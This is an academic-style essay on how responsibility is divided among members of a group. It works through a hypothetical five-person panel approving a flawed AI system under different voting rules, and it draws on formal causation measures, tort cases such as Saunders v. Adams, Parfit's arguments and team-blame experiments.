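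The efficiency condition is the weak point. The philosopher D. E. Cooper compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavor comes from the combination of ingredients, so that no ingredient contributes a definite part of it. If he is right, a group's blame cannot always be fully divided among its members. The paper acknowledges that Cooper would probably reject the condition. It is also unclear whose beliefs and costs to use, because a group does not have a state of mind in any obvious sense. The paper suggests using either one member's beliefs or those that society considers reasonable, and the table shows how much the choice can matter.

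### The power to guarantee prevention

The second approach starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Following recent work in AI, Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, interpret "could have" strictly to mean that the agent had a course of action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. In their first example, 15 kilograms of pollutant are enough to kill the fish in a river. One factory dumps 20 kilograms and another dumps 10. Only the first is responsible, because it could have saved the fish by holding back, whatever the other did.

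When the panel votes simultaneously, this makes all five reviewers responsible under rule A and none of them under rule B or C. The resulting responsibility gap is large. Of the 32 possible combinations of votes, 16 lead to release under rule B and 31 under rule C, and nobody is responsible in any of them.

In ten of the sixteen, two reviewers block, so each of the three approvals is a but-for cause of the injury. The guarantee test still excuses all three approvers, because none of them could be sure before the vote that exactly two colleagues would block. The test is reasonable as a description of what they knew, but much less reasonable as a condition of responsibility, since committee members almost never have a guarantee of anything.

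The power-to-prevent test disagrees with the definitions of actual causation mostly because of what it assumes about the other agents. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) translates a structural model into a game and proves that, under Halpern's modified definition, a group's choices are an actual cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy that would prevent it when the other agents act as the model prescribes. If the strategy must instead work whatever the others do, most reviewers fail the test.

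Power over an outcome can also mean the power to bring it about. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three kinds of causal responsibility. An agent has active responsibility if, given what it did, the others could not have prevented an outcome that was otherwise avoidable. It has passive responsibility if a different choice would have prevented the outcome with everyone else's choices held fixed. It has contributive responsibility if it belongs to a group whose actions produced the outcome and could not have done so without it. For a unanimous approval, this gives:

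| Responsibility of each reviewer | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | no | no | yes |
| Passive | yes | no | no |
| Contributive | yes | yes | yes |

Under rule C, no reviewer could guarantee that the company would not release the system, but each could guarantee that it would, and did. It is odd to excuse someone for lacking the power to stop a release that they could force. Under rule B, no reviewer alone had either power. Mu and Oren also propose three ways of measuring how much of each kind an agent has, based on counting possible histories, on their probabilities and on a measure from information theory. The three gave different results in a repeated game in which two agents choose whether to cooperate.

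### Looking forward and looking back

Baier and colleagues keep the idea of guaranteed prevention but apply it to coalitions, meaning groups that act together. They represent a situation as a game tree, which shows who chooses when, what each agent knows at that point and where each series of choices leads. A coalition can then be responsible in three ways, and in each case only the smallest sufficient coalitions count:

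- It is forward responsible if, from the start, it had a strategy that guaranteed the harm would not occur.
- It is strategically backward responsible if, at some point in what actually happened, it could still have guaranteed this, given what its members knew.
- It is causally backward responsible if it could have prevented the harm with the other agents' strategies held fixed. This is the but-for test applied to coalitions.

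The Shapley value turns these into individual shares. Suppose that under rule B reviewers 1 and 2 block and the other three approve:

| | Reviewers 1 and 2 (blocked) | Reviewers 3, 4 and 5 (approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/5 each | 1/5 each |
| Strategic backward, simultaneous votes | 1/5 each | 1/5 each |
| Strategic backward, open votes in turn | 0 | 1/3 each |
| Causal backward | 0 | 1/3 each |

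In the second row, the two reviewers who blocked surprisingly get the same share of responsibility as those who approved. This is because, with simultaneous votes, any three reviewers could have guaranteed safety by agreeing to block, including groups that contain one or both of these two. If the two vote first and in the open, each of the other three knows that one more block will stop the release, and the responsibility moves to them. Causal responsibility gives the sensible answer in both cases because it uses the actual votes.

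This approach leaves no gap on the panel. According to Baier and colleagues, everyone's share is 0 only if the harm could not have occurred or if all the agents together could not have prevented it. The shares can also reflect one agent's influence on another. In their example, three people need first aid after an accident, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first helps and the rest do not. If each of the other three would have done nothing regardless of what happened, their causal shares are 1/3 each. If the fourth would have helped on seeing the third help, the third's share rises to 2/3 and the second's and fourth's fall to 1/6 each. On the panel under rule B, if reviewers 2 and 3 copy reviewer 1 and all five approve, reviewer 1's share is 3/5 and everyone else's is 1/10. The shares are the same when reviewer 1 is instead a chair who can stop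 the release alone.

The approach loses the distinction between Suzy and Billy. Only the two together could have saved the bottle, so each gets a share of one half. Baier and colleagues accept this and ask us to replace the children with two assassins who fire at the same moment, unaware of each other. Morality and law would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. The example is persuasive for assassins, who both attempted murder, but less so for a panel that votes in turn under rule C, where the company releases the system at the first approval. Each reviewer's share is 1/5, including the four who approved a system that was already on the market.

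### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

Jiang and Naumov try to close the gap while still assigning responsibility to individuals. They first have the agents act in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Suppose two factories each hold 20 kilograms of pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive. If factory B decides second and sees that A hasn't dumped its pollutant, B can save the fish and is responsible if it dumps. A yield sign similarly determines which driver decides last, and so who is responsible for a crash.

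If A dumps, nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense. B can no longer save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival by holding back, because B might have dumped anyway. But A could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible if the fish died, so Jiang and Naumov call A second-order responsible. The first-order gap consists of the harmful combinations of choices for which nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense. An agent is second-order responsible if the actual choices fall in that gap and the agent could have guaranteed that they would not. The second-order gap consists of the harmful combinations for which nobody is responsible at either order, and higher orders are defined in the same way.

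A less formal example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If a reviewer was assigned, that reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned, the chair who should have assigned someone is second-order responsible. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap.

Jiang and Naumov prove that the process always ends. If n agents act once each, in turn, and at least one combination of choices would have avoided the harm, then someone is responsible for every harm at order n or lower, so the n-order gap is empty. The proof works backward from the last agent, using a list of choices that would have avoided the harm. If everyone else followed the list, the last agent could have prevented the harm by following it too, and is first-order responsible for not doing so. If everyone before the last two agents followed it, the second-to-last agent could have followed it as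 well, and then either the harm would not have occurred or the last agent would have been responsible for it. So if nobody is first-order responsible, the second-to-last agent is second-order responsible. Repeating this step back to the first agent adds at most one order per agent.

Now let three reviewers vote openly in turn, with two blocks needed to stop a flawed system. Four combinations of votes lead to harm:

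| Votes of reviewers 1, 2 and 3 | Responsible at first order | Responsible at second order |
|---|---|---|
| approve, approve, approve | nobody | 1 and 2 |
| approve, approve, block | nobody | 1 and 2 |
| approve, block, approve | 3 | not needed |
| block, approve, approve | 2 and 3 | not needed |

If all three approve, reviewer 1 is not responsible at first order, because a block would have left the decision to the others. Reviewer 2 is not responsible at first order either, because reviewer 3 would also have had to block to stop the release. But if reviewer 1 or reviewer 2 had blocked, a later reviewer would have had the power to stop the release and would have been responsible for not using it. Reviewers 1 and 2 are therefore second-order responsible. Reviewer 3 is not responsible at any order, because two approvals had already settled the matter.

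This result is plausible as an account of who could have kept the outcome undecided. After two approvals, nothing reviewer 3 did could matter, and the first two rows of the table rightly have the same entries whether reviewer 3 approves or blocks. But the result is hard to accept as a judgment of how the three reviewers behaved. They had the same file and the same duty, all three approved, and the count gives each of them a degree of 1/2. They differed only in their place in the order, which might be alphabetical. A reviewer who wants to avoid responsibility could ask to vote last.

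It is also unclear what the first two reviewers are responsible for. If reviewer 1 had blocked, the user might still have been injured. The only guaranteed improvement is that someone could have been held responsible, which may reasonably matter less to an injured user than the injury.

The same reasoning applies to the full panel. If five reviewers vote openly in turn and all approve, the results are:

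| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | all five | reviewers 1, 2 and 3 | reviewer 1 |
| At what order | first | third | fifth |

The order equals the number of blocks needed, so it gives the same information as the count, whose degrees are 1, 1/3 and 1/5. It also identifies particular people. Under rule C it identifies the first reviewer alone, as the definitions of actual causation do if the company releases the system at the first approval. Voting in turn also shrinks the first-order gap, from all 16 harmful combinations to 10 under rule B and from 31 to 30 under rule C.

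Jiang and Naumov prefer this to group responsibility because a group's members can pass the blame around in what they call a "circle of blame". Suppose three factories have 20 kilograms each, and A holds back while B and then C dump theirs. The smallest group that could have saved the fish consists of B and C, and each can blame the other. Only B is second-order responsible. This is an advantage for anyone who needs to identify one responsible party, though a panel under rule B still has three responsible members, all at the same order.

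### The price of closing every gap

Braham and van Hees's less demanding test closes the gap at first order, because it asks only whether an agent who caused the outcome had an option less likely to cause it. They identify causes by the NESS test. All five reviewers are therefore responsible under rule B, since each approval was a cause and a block would not have been. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call claims that individual responsibility falls short in such cases "too quick".

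Some gaps in responsibility remain even with this test. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. They go to different ones and miss each other. Neither had an option that would have made this less likely, so neither is responsible.

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes another kind of gap, which a review panel could easily produce. Suppose three reviewers vote separately on accuracy, security and privacy, and the company releases any system that wins a majority on each criterion. Reviewer 1 thinks the system fails only on accuracy, reviewer 2 only on security and reviewer 3 only on privacy. The system passes each vote two to one, so the company releases it although all three reviewers think it unfit. Pettit holds that none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that any one of them could have stopped the release by voting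 against the system on every criterion, and they consider such strategic voting a reasonable option. Whether it is reasonable is debatable for a reviewer who signs a statement that the security tests were adequate. A company can avoid the problem by adding a final vote on the release itself.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out gaps in responsibility only if it allows responsibility to fragment. A dictator is someone who can force any of the possible outcomes. Responsibility fragments if different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome.

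In their example, a hiring committee is tied between three candidates until the chair votes for Ben. Ben and Alice are both social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but is not responsible for the hiring of a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

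When a panel can choose only between release and no release, responsibility does not fragment, because all the approvers are responsible for the same thing. It can fragment when there is a third option, such as a limited release to a few testers. A reviewer who votes for the limited release may be responsible for the system being released at all, but not for its being released to everyone. If the system then injures a member of the public, the company has to decide how much the first fact matters compared with the second.

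Braham and van Hees accept fragmentation as the least bad choice, because a dictator concentrates power and a gap lets managers escape responsibility for disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal. But they see drawbacks in fragmented responsibility. It is hard for outsiders to follow, and anyone trying to avoid blame can dispute how much weight each feature should get. People who had equal influence over a decision may also end up with unequal responsibility for it.

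This account can also hold people responsible for an outcome they opposed. In the American presidential election of 2000, Ralph Nader's supporters in Florida and New Hampshire mostly opposed George W. Bush, but they could have made Bush's victory less likely by voting for Al Gore. They therefore share responsibility for it, while Gore's voters do not. A reviewer who holds out for the ideal safeguard while colleagues are split between release and a workable compromise is in a similar position to Nader's voters.

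## Court decisions and moral arguments about shared failures to prevent

Courts sometimes face two careless people who can each say that the other's carelessness made their own irrelevant. Legal writers often discuss this problem using *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a 1928 Supreme Court of Alabama case. A company rented a car to Bertie Green, who hit a woman named Adams. She sued the company for renting out a car with defective brakes, but there was also evidence that Green had sped across a crowded crossing without trying to brake.

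In the textbook version of the story, both failures are certain. The philosopher Enno Fischer, in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, models it with four variables:

- RB is 1 if the company repairs the brakes.
- AB is 1 if the driver applies them.
- BO is 1 if the brakes operate, so BO = RB × AB.
- PH is 1 if the car hits the pedestrian, so PH = 1 − BO.

RB and AB were both 0. Changing either one alone leaves BO at 0, so neither failure is a but-for cause. But if the driver had applied the brakes, the outcome would have depended on whether the company had repaired them, and vice versa. Each failure is therefore a cause under the original Halpern-Pearl definition. Each becomes pivotal after one other change, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under the modified definition, the two failures form one joint cause. This is rule C with two reviewers, since both had to act to prevent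 the harm.

### What the Alabama court decided

The company argued that it had no contract with Adams and that a car is not inherently dangerous. The court replied that anyone who rents out cars for use on public roads must take reasonable care to check them, to protect other people on the road as well as the driver. It added that the company had this duty, not just the employee who handled the rental.

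The court decided less about causation than many later writers have assumed. The evidence about the brakes conflicted. The trial judge refused to give two jury instructions that the company had requested to fit its claim that Green's failure to brake, and not any defect, caused the injury. The Supreme Court held that the instructions stated the law correctly and that the evidence entitled the company to them, and it sent the case back. It did not find that the brakes were defective, or say what would follow if they were defective and the driver never touched them.

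The law professor David Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, nevertheless reports that the company escaped liability because its negligence did not cause the accident. Wright (2001) describes the case the same way in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*. In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (Wright, 2025), he calls that description erroneous and says the court found too little evidence of a defect. His later description is more accurate, although the court reversed because of the refused instructions. The case offers little support for a reviewer's excuse that blocking would have been useless.

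Wright has also changed his mind about the textbook version. In 2001 he argued that only the driver's failure was a cause, because working brakes do nothing until someone presses the pedal. He contrasted this with Hart and Honoré's example of two people who must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire. Neither switch depends on the other, so if both people forget, both omissions are causes. By 2025 he held that only the defective brakes would be a cause, because they had already made braking impossible and nobody can cause the failure of a process that has already failed.

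Enno Fischer thinks neither failure has priority on the facts as usually given. Wright's earlier argument relied on an analogy with a fielder who catches a ball heading for a window while a second fielder stands ready behind him. We credit the first fielder with saving the window because the second might have missed. If a brick wall is behind the first fielder instead, it is much less plausible that he saved the window. Defective brakes are more like the wall, since they would certainly have failed.

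Further facts could make the two failures unequal. If the driver could have steered around the pedestrian, his conduct is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The company's failure keeps its degree of 1/2 under the original definition but is not part of a cause under the modified one. Similarly, a reviewer under rule C has a degree of 1 if she could have called a regulator who would certainly have stopped the release.

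Wright compares the Alabama case with a 2025 verdict in Florida, where a jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash. The driver had bent down to pick up his phone, and pressing the accelerator overrode the car's automatic braking. Wright treats both the driver's inattention and the car's failure to stop as but-for causes, assuming that an attentive driver would have had time to brake. Either safeguard alone would have prevented the crash, as under rule A, so each failure has a degree of responsibility of 1.

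### Two fires and one house

Courts have had less trouble with two harmful acts than with two omissions. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the court held a railroad liable for negligently starting one such fire, even though that fire was not a but-for cause of the damage.

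The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize American law and influence judges, adopted this approach in its Restatement (Third) of Torts, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) explains. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule but, as quoted by Reynolds and Scales (2010), also allows conduct to be a factual cause under section 27. Under section 27, if several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause without the others, each counts as a cause. According to Sebok (2024), a tort is complete when two wrongful acts, each sufficient to cause an injury, cause it at the same moment.

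Section 27's wording fits a unanimous vote under rule C, where any one approval would have been enough. It fits rule B less obviously, since no single approval is enough under that rule. But a comment to the section treats three people as causes when they carelessly lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, even though the weight of any two would have been enough. The five approvals under rule B would be causes for the same reason, as they are under the NESS test.

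Legal writers disagree about what happens when the other fire was nobody's fault. According to Wright, courts generally excuse a defendant who proves that innocent events would have caused the injury anyway, because the victim then can't claim that wrongdoing left them worse off. The victim can still make that claim if the other sufficient cause was also wrongful. David Fischer describes this distinction as older law that most modern authority rejects, and the second fire in *Anderson* was innocent.

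Suppose four reviewers carefully examine a system and miss a flaw that only a specialist could have found, while the specialist approves it without looking. Under rule B, the four careful approvals were enough for release. On Wright's account, the specialist could escape liability if the release would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway, but would not have this defense if the others had also been careless. The specialist's degree of responsibility is 1/3 in both cases because it does not depend on whether the other approvals were wrongful.

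Court decisions conflict when both causes are omissions. David Fischer discusses *Rouleau v. Blotner*, a New Hampshire case in which a driver turned without signaling in front of another driver who wasn't looking. The court held that the missing signal was not a cause of the crash. In *Kitchen Krafters v. Eastside Bank*, a Montana court allowed a jury to find that a bank's failure to disclose information caused a business to fail, even if a poor economy would have ruined it anyway. The Supreme Court of Alabama (1934) was divided in a later case about a defective brake, and one judge complained that the majority had ignored the possibility of two concurrent causes.

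The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with successive safeguards in *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995). A manufacturer had not adequately warned a surgeon that its breast implants could rupture, and argued that the surgeon would not have passed a warning on to the patient. The court refused to make the patient prove that the surgeon would have warned her, because she might then have recovered damages from neither the manufacturer nor the surgeon. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, notes that Wright would treat such a case as preemption, in which the intermediary's failure keeps the manufacturer's failure from being a cause. The court's approach seems fairer to the patient, but it does not establish that the missing warning made a difference.

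These decisions settle whether a failure was a cause, but not to what degree. American law came closest to measuring degree with the "substantial factor" test. Under the first Restatement, courts applying it were to consider, among other things, how many other factors contributed to the harm and how large their effects were. Wright objects that the test confused whether someone contributed to a harm with how far they should be held responsible for it. The Restatement (Third) dropped the test. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts found the reasons persuasive and returned to the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

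### Why duty comes first

Common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. A duty to act usually comes from a role, a relationship, a promise or having created the danger. An accountant who never heard of the flawed system has no such duty, so he did nothing wrong by staying silent. A claim against him therefore fails, and the court need not decide whether his silence caused the injury.

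Wright describes three stages: identify the wrongful conduct, ask whether it contributed to the injury, and then decide how far responsibility extends. Halpern's ranking by normality brings similar considerations into the definition of causation. Wright's order seems clearer, because a court can say that the accountant's silence made a difference without blaming him for it.

Duty also determines which counterfactual a court examines. In an example from David Fischer, a steam locomotive without a device for catching sparks sets fire to a field. If the railroad's only fault was to omit the device, the victim must show that the device would have stopped the spark, not just that there would have been no fire without the train. For a reviewer who never opened the file, the question is what would have happened if she had read it properly.

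Such questions become harder to answer when prevention would have required several people to cooperate. In *Zepik v. Tidewater Midwest*, a manufacturer had not reported a product defect to the United States Consumer Product Safety Commission. A federal appeals court held that the injured plaintiff had to prove that the report would have told the commission something new, that the commission would have found a defect and acted in time, and that its action would have prevented the accident. The court considered this chain of events too speculative. A user who sues a reviewer for failing to warn colleagues could face the same difficulty. Courts sometimes relax the burden of proof when the missing precaution was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred, and some presume that the precaution would have worked unless the defendant shows otherwise.

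It is also debatable whether the law should call omissions causes at all. The legal theorist Andrew Simester holds that an omission can cause a result, but that one person's failure to prevent a result cannot relieve another of causal responsibility for it. Stark (2025) replies in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* that Simester needs a fuller explanation of why omissions should count as causes and not as a separate ground of responsibility. A separate ground might lead to the same judgment for an injured user. The distinction would matter more for the formal measures, under which a reviewer whose omission is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

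### Who pays, and how much

When a court finds several defendants liable, it must decide what each owes. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any of them, though only once in total. A defendant who pays more than their share can usually seek contribution from the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only their own share, which in many places depends on comparative fault.

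Suppose the injured user wins $300,000 and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to reviewer 1, who never opened the file, and 15% to each of the other four. Under several liability, reviewer 1 owes $120,000 and the others owe $45,000 each. If reviewer 1 is bankrupt, the user receives only $180,000. Under joint and several liability, the user can still collect the full $300,000 from the other four, who then bear reviewer 1's share.

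Section 27 leaves this choice open. Sebok writes in *Damages* that section 12 of the Restatement's volume on remedies makes each of two simultaneous wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages.

| | Sum over the five reviewers | Depends on how many blocks were needed? | Depends on how careless each was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | can be more than 1 | yes | no |
| Shapley value, equal votes | 1 | no | no |
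| Apportionment by fault | 100% | no | yes |
| Joint and several liability | each owes the whole, payable once | no, if every approval is a cause | no, if all were negligent |

Apportionment by fault is therefore a share, although it divides the total by conduct rather than voting power. Joint and several liability in effect makes every reviewer with a degree above zero liable for the full amount, whatever the size of the degree, so it is neither a share nor a count. It resembles the count under rule A, where all five reviewers have a degree of 1, but it would also make each of them liable for the full amount under rules B and C.

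### Whether responsibility shrinks as the group grows

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues against dividing credit for an outcome equally among the people who produce it. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by raising a lift. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself, and a fifth person would take her place at the lift. If each of the four gets credit for a quarter of the rescue, joining counts as saving 25 lives, so on this view she should join. But 110 people survive if she goes elsewhere, and only 100 if she joins.

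The count is an even worse guide to what she should do. If she joins, the fifth person stays off the platform. If we hold that fact fixed, all hundred lives depend on her, so her degree of responsibility for the rescue is 1. If we treat the fifth person's absence as a change, her degree is 1/2, which still credits her with fifty lives. Neither a share nor a degree can replace a comparison of what will happen under each option.

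A defender of shares of responsibility can accept this and reply that shares are for dividing damages after the harm. That is a good reply for a court with $300,000 to allocate, but it gives no reason to think that each person did less wrong because more people could have prevented the harm.

An example from Parfit makes it hard to believe that an act is wrong only if it makes someone noticeably worse off. A thousand torturers each inflict severe pain on a different victim. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of all thousand victims, who together suffer as much as before. No torturer now makes any victim noticeably worse off, but the torturers are morally no better than before. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

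He identifies the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. This is very close to a joint cause under Halpern's modified definition. Under rule B, any three of the five reviewers form such a group, so his account cannot single out one guilty group. It does explain why none of the reviewers can excuse themselves by saying that one block would have changed nothing.

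The best argument for reduced responsibility is that the reviewer has less control. A reviewer with a veto can protect the user by herself, but a reviewer under rule B also needs two colleagues to block, so it may be unfair to expect as much of her. This argument depends on how many people had to cooperate, not on how many took part. The count also ignores the size of the panel, and in this respect it is consistent with Parfit's view.

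### Whether causation comes in degrees

These decisions and arguments leave open whether a degree of responsibility measures anything about causation. Kaiserman (2018), in *More of a Cause*, surveys attempts to explain what people mean when they call one event more of a cause than another. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that much ordinary thought depends on such comparisons, such as which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Most current theories, however, treat causation as a yes-or-no matter.

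The philosopher Carolina Sartorio thinks causation is a yes-or-no matter. Her *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* starts from the ethics of war, where Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. That argument assumes that causal contributions vary in size. In *More of a Cause?* (2019), Sartorio argues that they only appear to, and that the appearance can be explained away.

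In the river case, a factory that dumps twice as much waste causes twice as much pollution, so we can say that it caused more pollution without saying that it was more of a cause. This explanation is harder to give when the outcome has no parts. *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023), a reply to Sartorio, discusses a man who gets drunk on light beer and moonshine. The moonshine seems to be more of a cause of his drunkenness. A skeptic could answer that the moonshine put more alcohol in his blood, which is again a difference in amount.

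That answer does not work for the panel, because a release cannot be partial and all the approvals have equal weight. But the skeptic can give a simpler answer, that stopping the release took one block under rule A and five under rule C. This is a fact about the voting rules, and we can state it without saying that an approval under rule A is more of a cause than one under rule C.

The count of other votes that had to change is correct whether or not it measures causation. But if Sartorio is right, anyone who wants to blame a reviewer less because her degree of responsibility is low needs a separate moral argument, such as the one from control.

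### Gaining from the negligence of colleagues

David Fischer describes a policy of preventing each wrongdoer from "hiding behind the negligence of the other". The count does not fully follow this policy, because someone else's carelessness can lower a party's degree of responsibility even when the party's own conduct is the same. Suppose a reviewer under rule B approves a flawed system without reading the file. Her degree is 1 if two of her colleagues did their jobs and blocked the system, but only 1/3 if none did. Similarly, the rental company's degree is 1 if the driver pressed the brakes and 1/2 if he did not.

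The but-for test does worse, because it would clear her completely unless exactly two colleagues had blocked. Under the count, her colleagues' negligence can lower her degree of responsibility, but never to 0.

Judging each reviewer as if all her colleagues had done their duty does not remove the discount under rule B, because four diligent colleagues would have stopped the release without her and her approval would have caused no harm. She would be pivotal only if exactly two of them were diligent, and we have no reason based on duty to assume that number.

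A defender of the count can say that the discount is accurate, because a reviewer is further from being able to prevent the harm when nobody else blocks, and the count is supposed to measure that distance, not her negligence. This is a fair defense of the number, but it doesn't justify using the number to set damages or discipline. If five reviewers all ignored the file, their degree of 1/3 is no reason to punish each of them less than a reviewer who ignored it alone, since their conduct was the same and the injured user had even less protection.

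## Experiments on how people judge and act in groups

The degree of responsibility is based on the intuition that a single vote matters more in a close election. Psychologists have since tested how far people share that intuition by asking them to rate individual members of teams and committees. These ratings show how people judge responsibility, but they don't establish whether those judgments are correct. Other experiments test whether people behave worse or check less carefully when someone else could also prevent the harm.

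### Team games

In *Spreading the blame* (2010), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had people estimate the number of triangles in a complicated figure under time pressure. Each participant belonged to a team with three hypothetical players and then rated every player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, summarize the game. Different participants played under different rules:

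- Sum: the team won if the players' errors added up to six or less.
- Max: the team won if every player was off by two or less.
- Min: the team won if at least one player got the exact number.

If a good answer stands for blocking a flawed system and a loss stands for the injury, Min is rule A and Max is rule C.

When two players fail under Max, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and when all four fail, each has 1/4. Participants likewise gave a player less blame for a loss under Max, and less credit for a win under Min, the more teammates would have had to change to make that player pivotal. The number of changes needed predicted ratings better than a simple counterfactual model, which gives responsibility only to pivotal players, and better than a model that matched responsibility to each player's own performance. Miller cites this result as one of his reasons for preferring Chockler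 and Halpern's measure to other models of how people assign responsibility.

Blame also depended on the size of a player's error, not only on the number of changes. Under Max, errors of 3 and 4 both exceed the limit and do the same damage to the team, but participants gave more blame to players who were off by 4. People would presumably also blame a reviewer more for missing an obvious flaw than a subtle one.

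A simpler theory could explain much of this. Perhaps people just divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested that theory in *Finding fault* (2012). Their players had to click on a jumping dot a certain number of times, and the team won only if C and D both succeeded along with at least one of A and B. Observers then rated how much A was to blame for a loss:

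| Result | Players who failed | A's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone failed | 4 | 1/3 |
| Only C succeeded | 3 | 1/2 |
| Only B succeeded | 3 | 1/4 |

In the last two rows, observers blamed A more when C succeeded than when B did, as the count predicts. C's success brought A closer to being able to win the game for the team, while B's success made A's contribution unnecessary. Dividing a fixed amount of blame among the players who failed would give A the same share in both rows, since three players failed in each.

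But when everyone failed, observers blamed C and D more than A and B, although all four players have a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Only one pair of changes would make A pivotal (C and D both succeeding), while two pairs would make C pivotal (D succeeding together with either A or B). People apparently consider how many ways a player could have become pivotal, which the measure ignores. Zultan and colleagues extended the measure to include all of these ways.

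### Criticality before the event

The count also fails to predict the bystander effect. When several people see an attack that any one of them could stop, each feels less responsible for helping than a lone witness would. But if nobody helps, each was pivotal and so has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many there were. Five reviewers who all approve a flawed system under rule A also each have a degree of 1.

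Lagnado and colleagues explain the effect by criticality, which is how important a member seems for the outcome before anyone has acted. One way to define it is as the chance that the member will turn out to be pivotal. If each teammate is as likely to succeed as to fail, this chance equals the Banzhaf index. A member then has the same criticality in a team that needs everyone to succeed as in an equally large team that needs only one success, which does not match how people think about teams. An alternative rule of thumb gives full criticality to anyone whose success is necessary and divides it equally among members who can substitute for one another. When 40 participants rated how critical a player was in various team challenges, their ratings correlated at 0.97 with the rule of thumb and at 0.62 with the chance of being pivotal.

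The same participants then saw how nine sets of four challenges had turned out, and rated the responsibility of player A from 0 to 100. The table shows two of those sets:

| Set | A's criticality | A's degree of responsibility | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 31 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 54 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 25 |
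| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 66 |

In set 1, where criticality stays the same, ratings rise with the degree of responsibility, but a player with three times the degree gets less than twice the rating. In set 2, a player with a degree of 1/2 gets a rating of 66 if the team could not have won without him and 25 if two others could have taken his place.

Across all the challenges, the count alone correlated with the ratings at 0.77 and criticality alone at 0.67, while a weighted average of the two reached 0.90. This is good evidence that people consider both. It is weaker evidence for the formula 1/(k + 1), because replacing the count with the simple counterfactual model, which made nearly the same predictions for these challenges, lowered the correlation only to 0.89. The case for the count depends on details such as the difference between 48 and 58 in set 1, which cannot be explained by a model whose predictions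 depend only on whether A was pivotal.

The result hardest to reconcile with the count came from teams in which every player failed. With four players, the count gives each a degree of 1 if one success would have been enough and 1/4 if all four had to succeed. Participants instead gave player A more responsibility when all four had to succeed. This suggests that people might hold the five reviewers more responsible under rule C, where all five had to block, than under rule A.

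That prediction depends on what people regard as the panel's goal. A reviewer's block may be necessary for stopping a flawed system, or her approval may be necessary for releasing it, and the voting rule affects these in opposite ways. Lagnado and colleagues mention a more general definition of criticality that can also handle a majority vote:

criticality = 1 − Pr(the group reaches its goal if the member fails) / Pr(the group reaches its goal if the member succeeds)

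If each colleague is equally likely to block or approve, this gives the following values for the panel. The last two rows show the average of criticality and the degree of responsibility after a unanimous approval. The equal weights are only for illustration.

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Criticality for stopping the release | 0.06 | 0.55 | 1 |
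| Criticality for getting it released | 1 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Average, if the goal is to stop it | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Average, if the goal is release | 1 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

A person who thinks of the reviewers as guards who failed to stop something would judge them slightly more responsible under rule C than under rule A. Someone who thinks of them as partners in a decision to release would judge them far more responsible under rule A, even though the votes and the equations are the same. This extrapolates from games about clicking on dots, so it should not carry much weight, but it suggests that writing in a report that the reviewers "failed to block" the system could give readers a different impression from writing that they "approved" it.

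### Committee votes

*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiments closest to the five-reviewer panel. In most of the scenarios, a five-member political committee votes on a policy that needs between one and five votes to pass. If the policy is to release a system, requiring five votes corresponds to rule A, three to rule B and one to rule C.

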